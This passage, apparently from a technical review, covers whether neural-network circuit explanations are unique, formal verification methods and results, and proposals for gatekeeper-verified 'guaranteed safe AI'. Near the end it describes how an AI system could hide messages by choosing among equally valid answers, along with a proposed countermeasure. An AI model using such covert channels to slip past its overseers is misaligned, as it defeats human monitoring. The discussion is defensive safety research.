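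Some of these alternatives would fail a further test. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the last neuron. Those two gates give different outputs only for a combination of values that no ordinary input produces, as with the rival explanation above, so an intervention could decide between them. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had already passed interchange interventions, but some may differ only slightly. For example, if a value passes unchanged through two layers, an analyst can locate it in either one.

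### Whether language models have the same problem

Three studies from 2026 looked for competing explanations in pretrained language models. Makou and colleagues compared circuits from different inputs. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* compared circuits that the same software found under different settings. Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of a small group of neurons.

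| Study | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Copy the token that followed the same sequence earlier |
| Mahale | GPT-2 small | Complete "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary" |
| Yavuz | Four models, 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters | Answer questions about capitals and two-step questions |

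Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, using sequences of tokens that ranged from rare to common. In the largest model, circuits for tokens of different frequency shared about 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits for tokens of the same frequency shared just 38.5%, so most of the difference came from the circuit search rather than from token frequency.

The circuits also functioned similarly. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange accuracy in these models was at least 0.94 when the two inputs came from different bands, almost exactly the same as when they came from the same band.

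A method that could not detect different mechanisms would have given similar results, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between two rules depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorised pair. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. In all six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect a real difference. However, the circuits in the main experiment were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones, but circuits from the more common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

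Mahale got quite different results. He ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, just under half of which produced a usable circuit. He summarised each resulting circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, with 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Fixing the most influential setting, the score used to evaluate circuits, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

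Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored statements about size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the search did better than chance, but two analysts using it could not rely on getting the same answer.

Mahale also tested whether his circuits were interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but circuits with nothing in common would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

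κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as a reply to Makou and colleagues.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits that barely do the task can't show whether a model has several ways of doing it well. In the study by Makou and colleagues, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Kappa was also close to zero for Mahale's larger circuits, but those circuits made few mistakes, and two slightly damaged copies of one mechanism could easily fail on different examples.

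Mahale's correction for chance is still a fair criticism of one piece of evidence from Makou and colleagues, who report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of individual examples. Two unrelated circuits that were each right 90% of the time would agree on 82%. But Makou and colleagues' case depends more on the shared connections and the interchange interventions, which Mahale did not test. Both studies nevertheless show that a single run of a circuit search does not identify "the" mechanism. Mahale's result covers one model and one task, and nobody knows how it would change in larger models.

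Yavuz used questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The final answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

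The full group was rarely needed to change the answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 of its subsets and found that one to eight neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

The models could still have had a single mechanism in those 17 cases, because the neurons' effects roughly added up and the answer changed once the total was large enough. If each of 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 1 and the lead was just under 4, any four of them could change the answer. An analyst would count 495 minimal groups, although the mechanism was a single sum. Yavuz's data are consistent with this explanation. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a small lead but only 4 of the 13 with a large one, although he chose the dividing line between small and large after seeing some of the results.

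### Interventions and searches that mislead

Yavuz also found a group of 12 neurons that passed several of the usual checks for the wrong reason. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead on capital questions by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect held on new questions. But overwriting the same neurons with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the answers. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on. There was no evidence that they carried information about a particular country.

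An intervention can also create an effect by activating a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that the model does not normally use for the behaviour. Suppose unit x carries a feature but has no connection to the output, while unit y affects the output but is 0 on both the base and the source input. If x is 0 on the base and 2 on the source, overwriting both units with their source values leaves the output unchanged, because y stays at 0. But an analyst who searches for a direction in activation space may choose the diagonal between x and y and overwrite only the component along it. This moves (x, y) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output changes because y is now active, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the diagonal normally carries the feature to the output. The analyst can expose the error by overwriting each unit separately, then both together.

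As Méloux and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the aim is to steer the model, but it does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour.

Some methods can produce plausible explanations even for a network with random weights. Such a network still tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so a sparse autoencoder may find readable features in it. A flexible search can also fit noise. For example, a linear probe on 1,000 activations can fit practically any labels for 800 examples, so a perfect score on those examples isn't evidence that the network represents the labels. Testing on new examples can reveal this overfitting, but it doesn't show whether a pattern comes from training or was already present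 in the inputs.

An analyst can test whether an explanation reflects what a network learned by giving the same network new random weights and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for a mechanism. If the new explanations are just as convincing, the original ones are weak evidence of what the network learned. Comparisons with random neurons or random circuits can't replace this test, because they show only whether the chosen parts matter more than others in the same trained network.

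### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts correctly or lets people control the system. This is reasonable when the surviving explanations agree on every case that matters. If many circuits contain the same copying mechanism, an engineer may not care which circuit the search returns. The argument is weaker when the explanations disagree about an untested situation, since a safety claim may depend on which is right. The analyst then needs to test that situation.

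Méloux and colleagues found that using simplicity as a tie-breaker did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Training does not necessarily produce the simplest mechanism, even though a short explanation is easier to check.

They see more promise in requiring an explanation to pass several different tests, and in stricter versions of causal abstraction that account for every part of the network, including those the explanation leaves out. Using several tests helps only if a wrong explanation would fail at least one. For example, Yavuz's neurons on the capital questions passed three checks that a constant signal could also pass.

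Researchers can sometimes establish that two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour. If both models use the same algorithm, a variant's activations should be about as similar to the other model's as to its original's. They tested this on networks built to carry out six known algorithms. Networks that sorted their inputs and networks that counted them averaged only 0.01 when compared with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

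On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. An analyst might therefore be able to explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family. But the method depends on knowing which parts are safe to change, so a mistake in the original circuit could affect the comparison.

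### A checklist for readers

Someone reading a claim about a network's mechanism can check the following:

- **The rival:** Which other explanation did the researchers consider, and on which test would it have given a different result?
- **The circuit:** Did they keep only the connections they selected, and did they look for backups?
- **The replacement values:** Did the effect persist when they used activations from comparable inputs instead of zeros?
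- **The intervention:** Could it have activated a pathway that the network does not normally use?
- **The repeats:** Did other data and other reasonable settings lead to the same conclusion?
- **The random network:** Would the whole procedure have produced an equally convincing explanation of a network that had learned nothing?
- **The wording:** Do the researchers claim to have found one set of parts that is sufficient, or the only mechanism?

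## Proving that a network has a stated property

Formal verification of a neural network treats the trained weights as fixed numbers in a formula and works out which outputs the formula can produce. Unlike tests of a mechanism, a proof can cover every input in a region, and it does not require understanding the mechanism.

### Posing the question

A property of a network f combines a region X of inputs with a condition on the output:

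for every x in X, f(x) satisfies the condition

For an image classifier, X might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than a small amount ε. The condition might be that the correct label still gets the highest score. Researchers call this property *local robustness*, and it covers only versions of that one photograph.

A solver looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample can exist, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

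### Bounding the output

Consider a tiny network with one input:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is always at least 0.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of possible values at each step. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is too wide to prove the property.

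The true value of y is always 1, because (x + 1) − x = 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it lets the first term take its value at x = 0 while the second takes its value at x = 1. Splitting the range of x reduces the error:

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

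The two halves cover the whole range, so y is at least 0.5 everywhere. In this procedure, called *branch and bound*, the solver bounds the output and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Pieces of width w give bounds of 1 − w and 1 + w, so proving that y is at least 0.99 takes 100 pieces. Cutting each of five inputs into 100 pieces would give ten billion boxes, and an image has thousands of inputs.

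Better bounds reduce the need to split. *Linear bound propagation* keeps each bound as a formula in the input instead of two numbers. In the example, x then cancels and the solver gets y = 1 immediately. It is harder when a ReLU's input may be positive or negative. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the solver can enclose ReLU(x) between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1

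The upper line gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. The lower line gives y ≤ x + 1 − αx, which shows that y is at most 2 with α = 0 and at most 1 with α = 1. The true range is 0 to 1, so choosing α = 1 makes the bounds exact. Interval arithmetic would give −1 to 2. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 edition of this annual contest for verification tools, adjusts such bounds by gradient ascent.

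Solvers can split on a ReLU instead of an input. One branch assumes that the ReLU is active and passes its input through unchanged, and the other assumes that it outputs 0. Within each branch the ReLU is linear, so it no longer loosens the bounds.

### Searching exactly

Once a solver has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear and standard methods can check the property exactly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that usually avoids trying most of them. It extends the simplex method, which finds values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

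The Reluplex paper illustrates the method with a network that returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged. Its hidden units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. Reluplex must determine whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0, then raises the output to 0.5 by raising the first hidden unit's output to 0.5. That unit's value before the ReLU is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to match, and the equations then require x = 0.5. The second unit now has −0.5 before its ReLU and 0 after it, which is consistent with the ReLU function. Reluplex has found a valid input without guessing whether either ReLU is active.

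When such repairs don't work, Reluplex splits the search into two branches, one that assumes the ReLU is active and one that assumes it is inactive. Katz and colleagues had it split on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. Each assumption narrows the possible values of other variables, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. A branch is contradictory if some variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit. If every branch is contradictory, no counterexample exists.

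### The aircraft-collision networks

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Together the networks needed less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

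Two of the properties required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks they applied to, taking about 7.8 hours of computing for the first and 3.5 for the second. A third property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in nearly 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

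A fourth property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. This behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was wrong. A solver can therefore expose a bad specification, much as a strong search does.

Verification has become far faster since then. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the contest's questions about these networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winner took less than three seconds on many of them, although it ran on a graphics processor.

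### What solvers could prove in 2026

The contest, VNN-COMP, gives every tool hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 regular sets of questions. The 2026 contest was larger, with 13 tools and 24 regular sets. In it, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It decided all the questions about small sentence classifiers, which made up nearly a third of the total, and 91% of the rest.

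| Networks | Parameters | Property | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label stays the same throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
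| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but their attention calculations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The CIFAR-100 and transformer question sets leave out questions that a simple method could prove, so their shares describe hard cases. For the traffic signs, all 36 decisions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any classifier robust for any image.

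Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result deserves caution because the proposers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof was unlikely to be detected. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers elsewhere as incorrect.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 image classifier in the contest labeled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the solver proved it correct and robust on 66.0% of them when each pixel could change by 2/255 of the brightness range. A network trained for changes of 8/255 labeled 57.2% correctly, and the solver proved it correct and robust on 35.5%.

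### Why some questions stay out of reach

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always find one quickly could also be used to solve a large class of hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

One of the contest's sets of questions makes the connection concrete by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the unit

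ReLU(y − x − z)

outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can also compute

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the puzzle. Asking whether the network has such an input is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular questions may be easy. Four tools solved all 100 of the contest's puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. If so, a method that is fast in every case is unlikely, but this would not rule out proofs for particular systems.

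Loose bounds create a more immediate problem in deep networks, because errors build up from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives a and b again. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each a range of −2 to 2 after both layers. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed range would be 1,024 times as wide as the true range. Linear bounds avoid this error, but they add some slack at every ReLU whose state is unknown. That slack leaves more ReLUs undecided in later layers, and each may require another split.

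### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network may therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that add in a different order, which is one way a verified network can still fail. The solver also rounds its calculations. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error and reset part of the calculation when the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

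VNN-COMP's organisers faced the same problem when tools disagreed. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the input limits, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to a relaxed version of it. Since 2026, the organisers have required counterexamples to lie exactly within the limits, and they run each one through the network with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues accept that verdicts very close to a boundary may still depend on how the computer does arithmetic.

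Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The contest recorded 94 answers from one leading tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner had one such answer. A false proof is especially hard to notice unless another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

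### What Rice's theorem forbids

Some critics argue that universal verification of AI safety is impossible. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice's theorem of 1953, among other results, to support this claim. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

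No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "open the valve". If one could, we could use it to decide whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then outputs "open the valve". The new program outputs the phrase only if P finishes, so checking the new program would tell us whether P does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every given program finishes.

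Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and a network with fixed weights always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Checking them all would take far too long, but it would eventually finish, so the theorem is no obstacle. The same is true of a language model with fixed limits on its prompt and reply. The theorem becomes relevant if the model can write and run arbitrary programs on an idealised machine with unlimited memory. Real machines have limited memory, so in practice the obstacle is still the size of the calculation.

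Engineers can also use only programs they know how to verify, and reject any for which the checker returns "unknown". A supporter of provable safety made this point in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post by Andrew Dickson.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related result using unusually strict definitions. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and artificial general intelligence as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that no system can meet both definitions if people also assume it is safe. This rules out a guarantee of perfection in a universal system, but it has little bearing on whether an aircraft controller can keep to a stated limit.

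### Proofs about models of the world

Even a flawless proof can't show that a program or its specification fits the world. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made this objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He recalled that an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had detected the rising moon. Smith argued that a program acts on a model of the world, which always leaves things out. People write the specification in terms of a model too, so a correctness proof can show only that the program and the specification agree.

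In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished programs as abstract objects from programs running on physical machines. Mathematicians can prove theorems about abstract programs, but what a machine does depends on causes such as heat and worn parts, so claims about it need observation and can always turn out to be wrong. Fetzer concluded that proof could not guarantee how a running program would perform.

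Fetzer's article drew angry letters from computer scientists. Defenders of program verification replied that nobody serious had claimed certainty about physical machines, and that engineers use mathematics in the same way to calculate whether a bridge will stand. They were right about the value of proofs, but they conceded Fetzer's main point. Engineers can narrow the gap between a proof and the physical machine by also modelling the compiler and the chip and proving properties of those models, but each added model rests on assumptions that only measurement can support.

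The proof for ACAS Xu concerns five input numbers that describe an aircraft ahead. It doesn't show that the sensors measure these numbers correctly or that the aircraft using the system turns as instructed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof to powerful AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the actions meet the specification according to the model. They would make developers responsible for showing that such a guarantee holds for systems above some level of risk or capability.

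Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a "gatekeeper" that stands between an AI system and its surroundings. The system must give the gatekeeper a proof that each action it proposes is safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be a small, simple program. This avoids having to analyse the weights of a huge network, but the safety guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

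Suppose the hospital robot's engineers build a gatekeeper to prevent collisions with stationary obstacles. If the robot travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at a rate a, it stops within

v · t + v²/(2a)

They don't know the exact braking rate, but they assume it is always at least 1 metre per second squared and the reaction time is at most 0.2 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot then stops within 0.7 metres, so the gatekeeper allows it to move only when it has at least that much clear space. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 1.2 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is now false, so the robot may hit something.

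Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models for the dangers that matter most. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He expects that even with such rules, engineers could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues similarly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling the biology that some proposals would require "wildly past the state of the art".

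Nora Ammann, another supporter of the approach, answers that a model can be useful without being precise. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she proposes *sound overapproximation*, in which the model includes everything that could really happen, and possibly more. The robot's minimum braking rate is an assumption of this kind. It supports a guarantee if the true rate never falls below the minimum, even though it doesn't predict the exact stopping point. A gatekeeper that uses such a model may forbid actions that would have been safe.

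She also wants a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup when they differ. The robot could measure its braking rate and halve its speed on a slippery floor, which would reduce its stopping distance there to 0.35 metres. Some designs need to verify only the next few steps, by checking that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. In reply to Dickson, Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

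A guarantee applies only if its model matches the world, and monitoring tests that condition. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in objecting, in the discussion of Ammann's essay, that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch in time and the backup works. For example, the monitor might not detect that the floor is wet until the robot brakes to avoid a patient.

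Proofs about biology can require demanding models. Ammann suggests that proving a virus cannot infect people would not require simulating the whole body. The proof could check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rule out any combination that might let the virus in. This would also exclude some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Omohundro suggests a more modest scheme for machines that make DNA, in which a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the gatekeeper would block everything else. The gatekeeper would only have to compare sequences, not predict their biological effects, although the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

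An AI system could also hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers. Choosing one of 1,024 equally valid plans can convey ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so she also allows a weaker version that limits the number of choices.

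The most serious disagreement is about scope. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the risks of general AI systems to argue that it is important. Another commenter asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need. Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuitable for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it for areas like electrical grids and supply chains, and for securing software, where engineers have already built seL4, a verified operating system kernel.

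Ammann also expects AI to reduce the labour that verification requires, and a result from VNN-COMP 2026 supports this expectation. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 questions, and none of its answers were marked incorrect. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But Vibecheck answers questions that people have already written as exact conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, so its success is not evidence that AI can supply a sound model of a hospital or a human cell. When Hatfield-Dodds called the wider proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, one defender replied that less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper and that funded projects would test the proposal.

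## Turning an understood mechanism into a bound or an estimate

The solvers in VNN-COMP bound a network's outputs without needing to know what algorithm it uses, and many of the properties they check concern a small region around one input. Knowing the mechanism can greatly reduce the work of proving how accurate a network is over all its inputs, because the mechanism shows which inputs the network handles in the same way. An analyst can also use the mechanism to estimate the accuracy. The estimate carries no guarantee, but it may be much closer to the true value than a proven bound.

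### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer, attention-only transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained it 151 times from different random starting weights, and the resulting networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

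The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention layer gives each of the four numbers a score, which rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number and hardly depends on the order of the numbers. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. The layer then raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention that number received.

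If the input is 40, 35, 35, 35, the 40 gets more than 99% of the attention. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only about 53%, so the copying step favours the right answer only narrowly. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

### Fewer cases to check

Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

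The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the input multiplies the computation by at least 64, so the researchers could use it only for inputs of up to four numbers.

A second proof uses the fact that attention adds up separate contributions. Take the input 50, 7, 23, 12. With the largest and the last number fixed, whether a given wrong answer scores higher than 50 depends on a sum with one term for each number. If the wrong answer scores higher with the terms for 7 and 23, it would also score higher if both were replaced by whichever number raises the wrong answer's score more. So if the network is right on both 50, 7, 7, 12 and 50, 23, 23, 12, it must be right on the original input. This argument ignores the small effect of order, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order. The calculation then needs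 only inputs with at most three different numbers, and the work grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

A third proof also uses what the researchers know about attention. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the researchers can assume the most harmful one every time instead of treating each one separately. The amount of computation then grows roughly with the square of the range.

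| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed (average of 151 networks) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The networks are the same in every row. The guaranteed accuracy falls because an input counts as wrong unless the proof shows that the network gets it right.

Knowing which quantities hardly vary makes a short proof tighter. Suppose an analyst needs the lowest value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y + z, y lies between 0 and 10, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, although the true minimum is −0.1. The bound is loose because the two calculations use different values of y, which is the same weakness that interval arithmetic has. But g depends mostly on y, and its average over z is −y, so the analyst can move that average into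 the first calculation. The first part is then y − y = 0, the remainder is z, which is at least −0.1, and the bound is exact. Without this trick, the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof drops from 0.702 to 0.349.

A bound of this kind also indicates how good the explanation behind it is. Ablation tests usually replace the unexplained parts of a network with average or random activations, whereas a proof must assume the most harmful values. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. The accuracy of this approximation varies across the 151 networks, and the same proof tended to give a higher bound in networks where the approximation was more accurate. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the approximation's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

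In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. They wanted such criteria partly because two groups had given incompatible explanations of the same model. Turning each explanation into a proof would give researchers two bounds to compare. The comparison might not show which explanation is right, because a low bound can come from a clumsy proof as well as from a wrong explanation.

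Gross and colleagues tried their method on another 604 networks with inputs of different lengths, but the task was still to find the largest number. They also had little success shortening the part of the proof that deals with copying. That part still required multiplying out the full matrices, and they suggest that this is partly because they did not understand how the network fits the copying of 64 numbers into 32 dimensions.

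### Why small errors grow in a proof

The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each made up of one strong pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise. If the proof multiplies the matrices first and then separates the pattern from the noise, the noise in the product is small. To save operations, Gross and colleagues tried to separate the pattern from the noise in each matrix before multiplying. The proof then had to assume that the four remainders combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless because the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

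For example, a sum of 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01 at random, is typically about 0.1 from zero because most of them cancel. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 1 from zero. If each result feeds into another sum of the same kind, the worst case is 100 times the typical case after two steps and 10,000 times after four, and a large language model has far more steps.

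An analyst could avoid assuming the worst case by proving that the errors cancel in the particular network. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why they cancel. If so, an analyst might understand every important part of a large network and still have no short proof of its accuracy. Gross and colleagues suggest making assumptions about what is typical instead of assuming the worst case.

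### Estimating instead of proving

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to a network with the same task. He tried to estimate the average probability the network gives to the right answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs, now calls such figures *mechanistic estimates*. They are deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

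ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example. Suppose a function takes n yes-or-no inputs, its average output is 0 by a crude argument, and a test of 100 inputs gives an output of 1 every time. A statistician would estimate the average at about 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ. It counts the 100 observed outputs and leaves the others at 0, because nothing in the argument links the observed outputs to the rest. This looks perverse if the function always outputs 1. ARC replies that there must then be a short reason why it does, and that the estimator should receive that reason as part of its input.

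In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* introduced a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing such estimates. It judges the estimates by two criteria.

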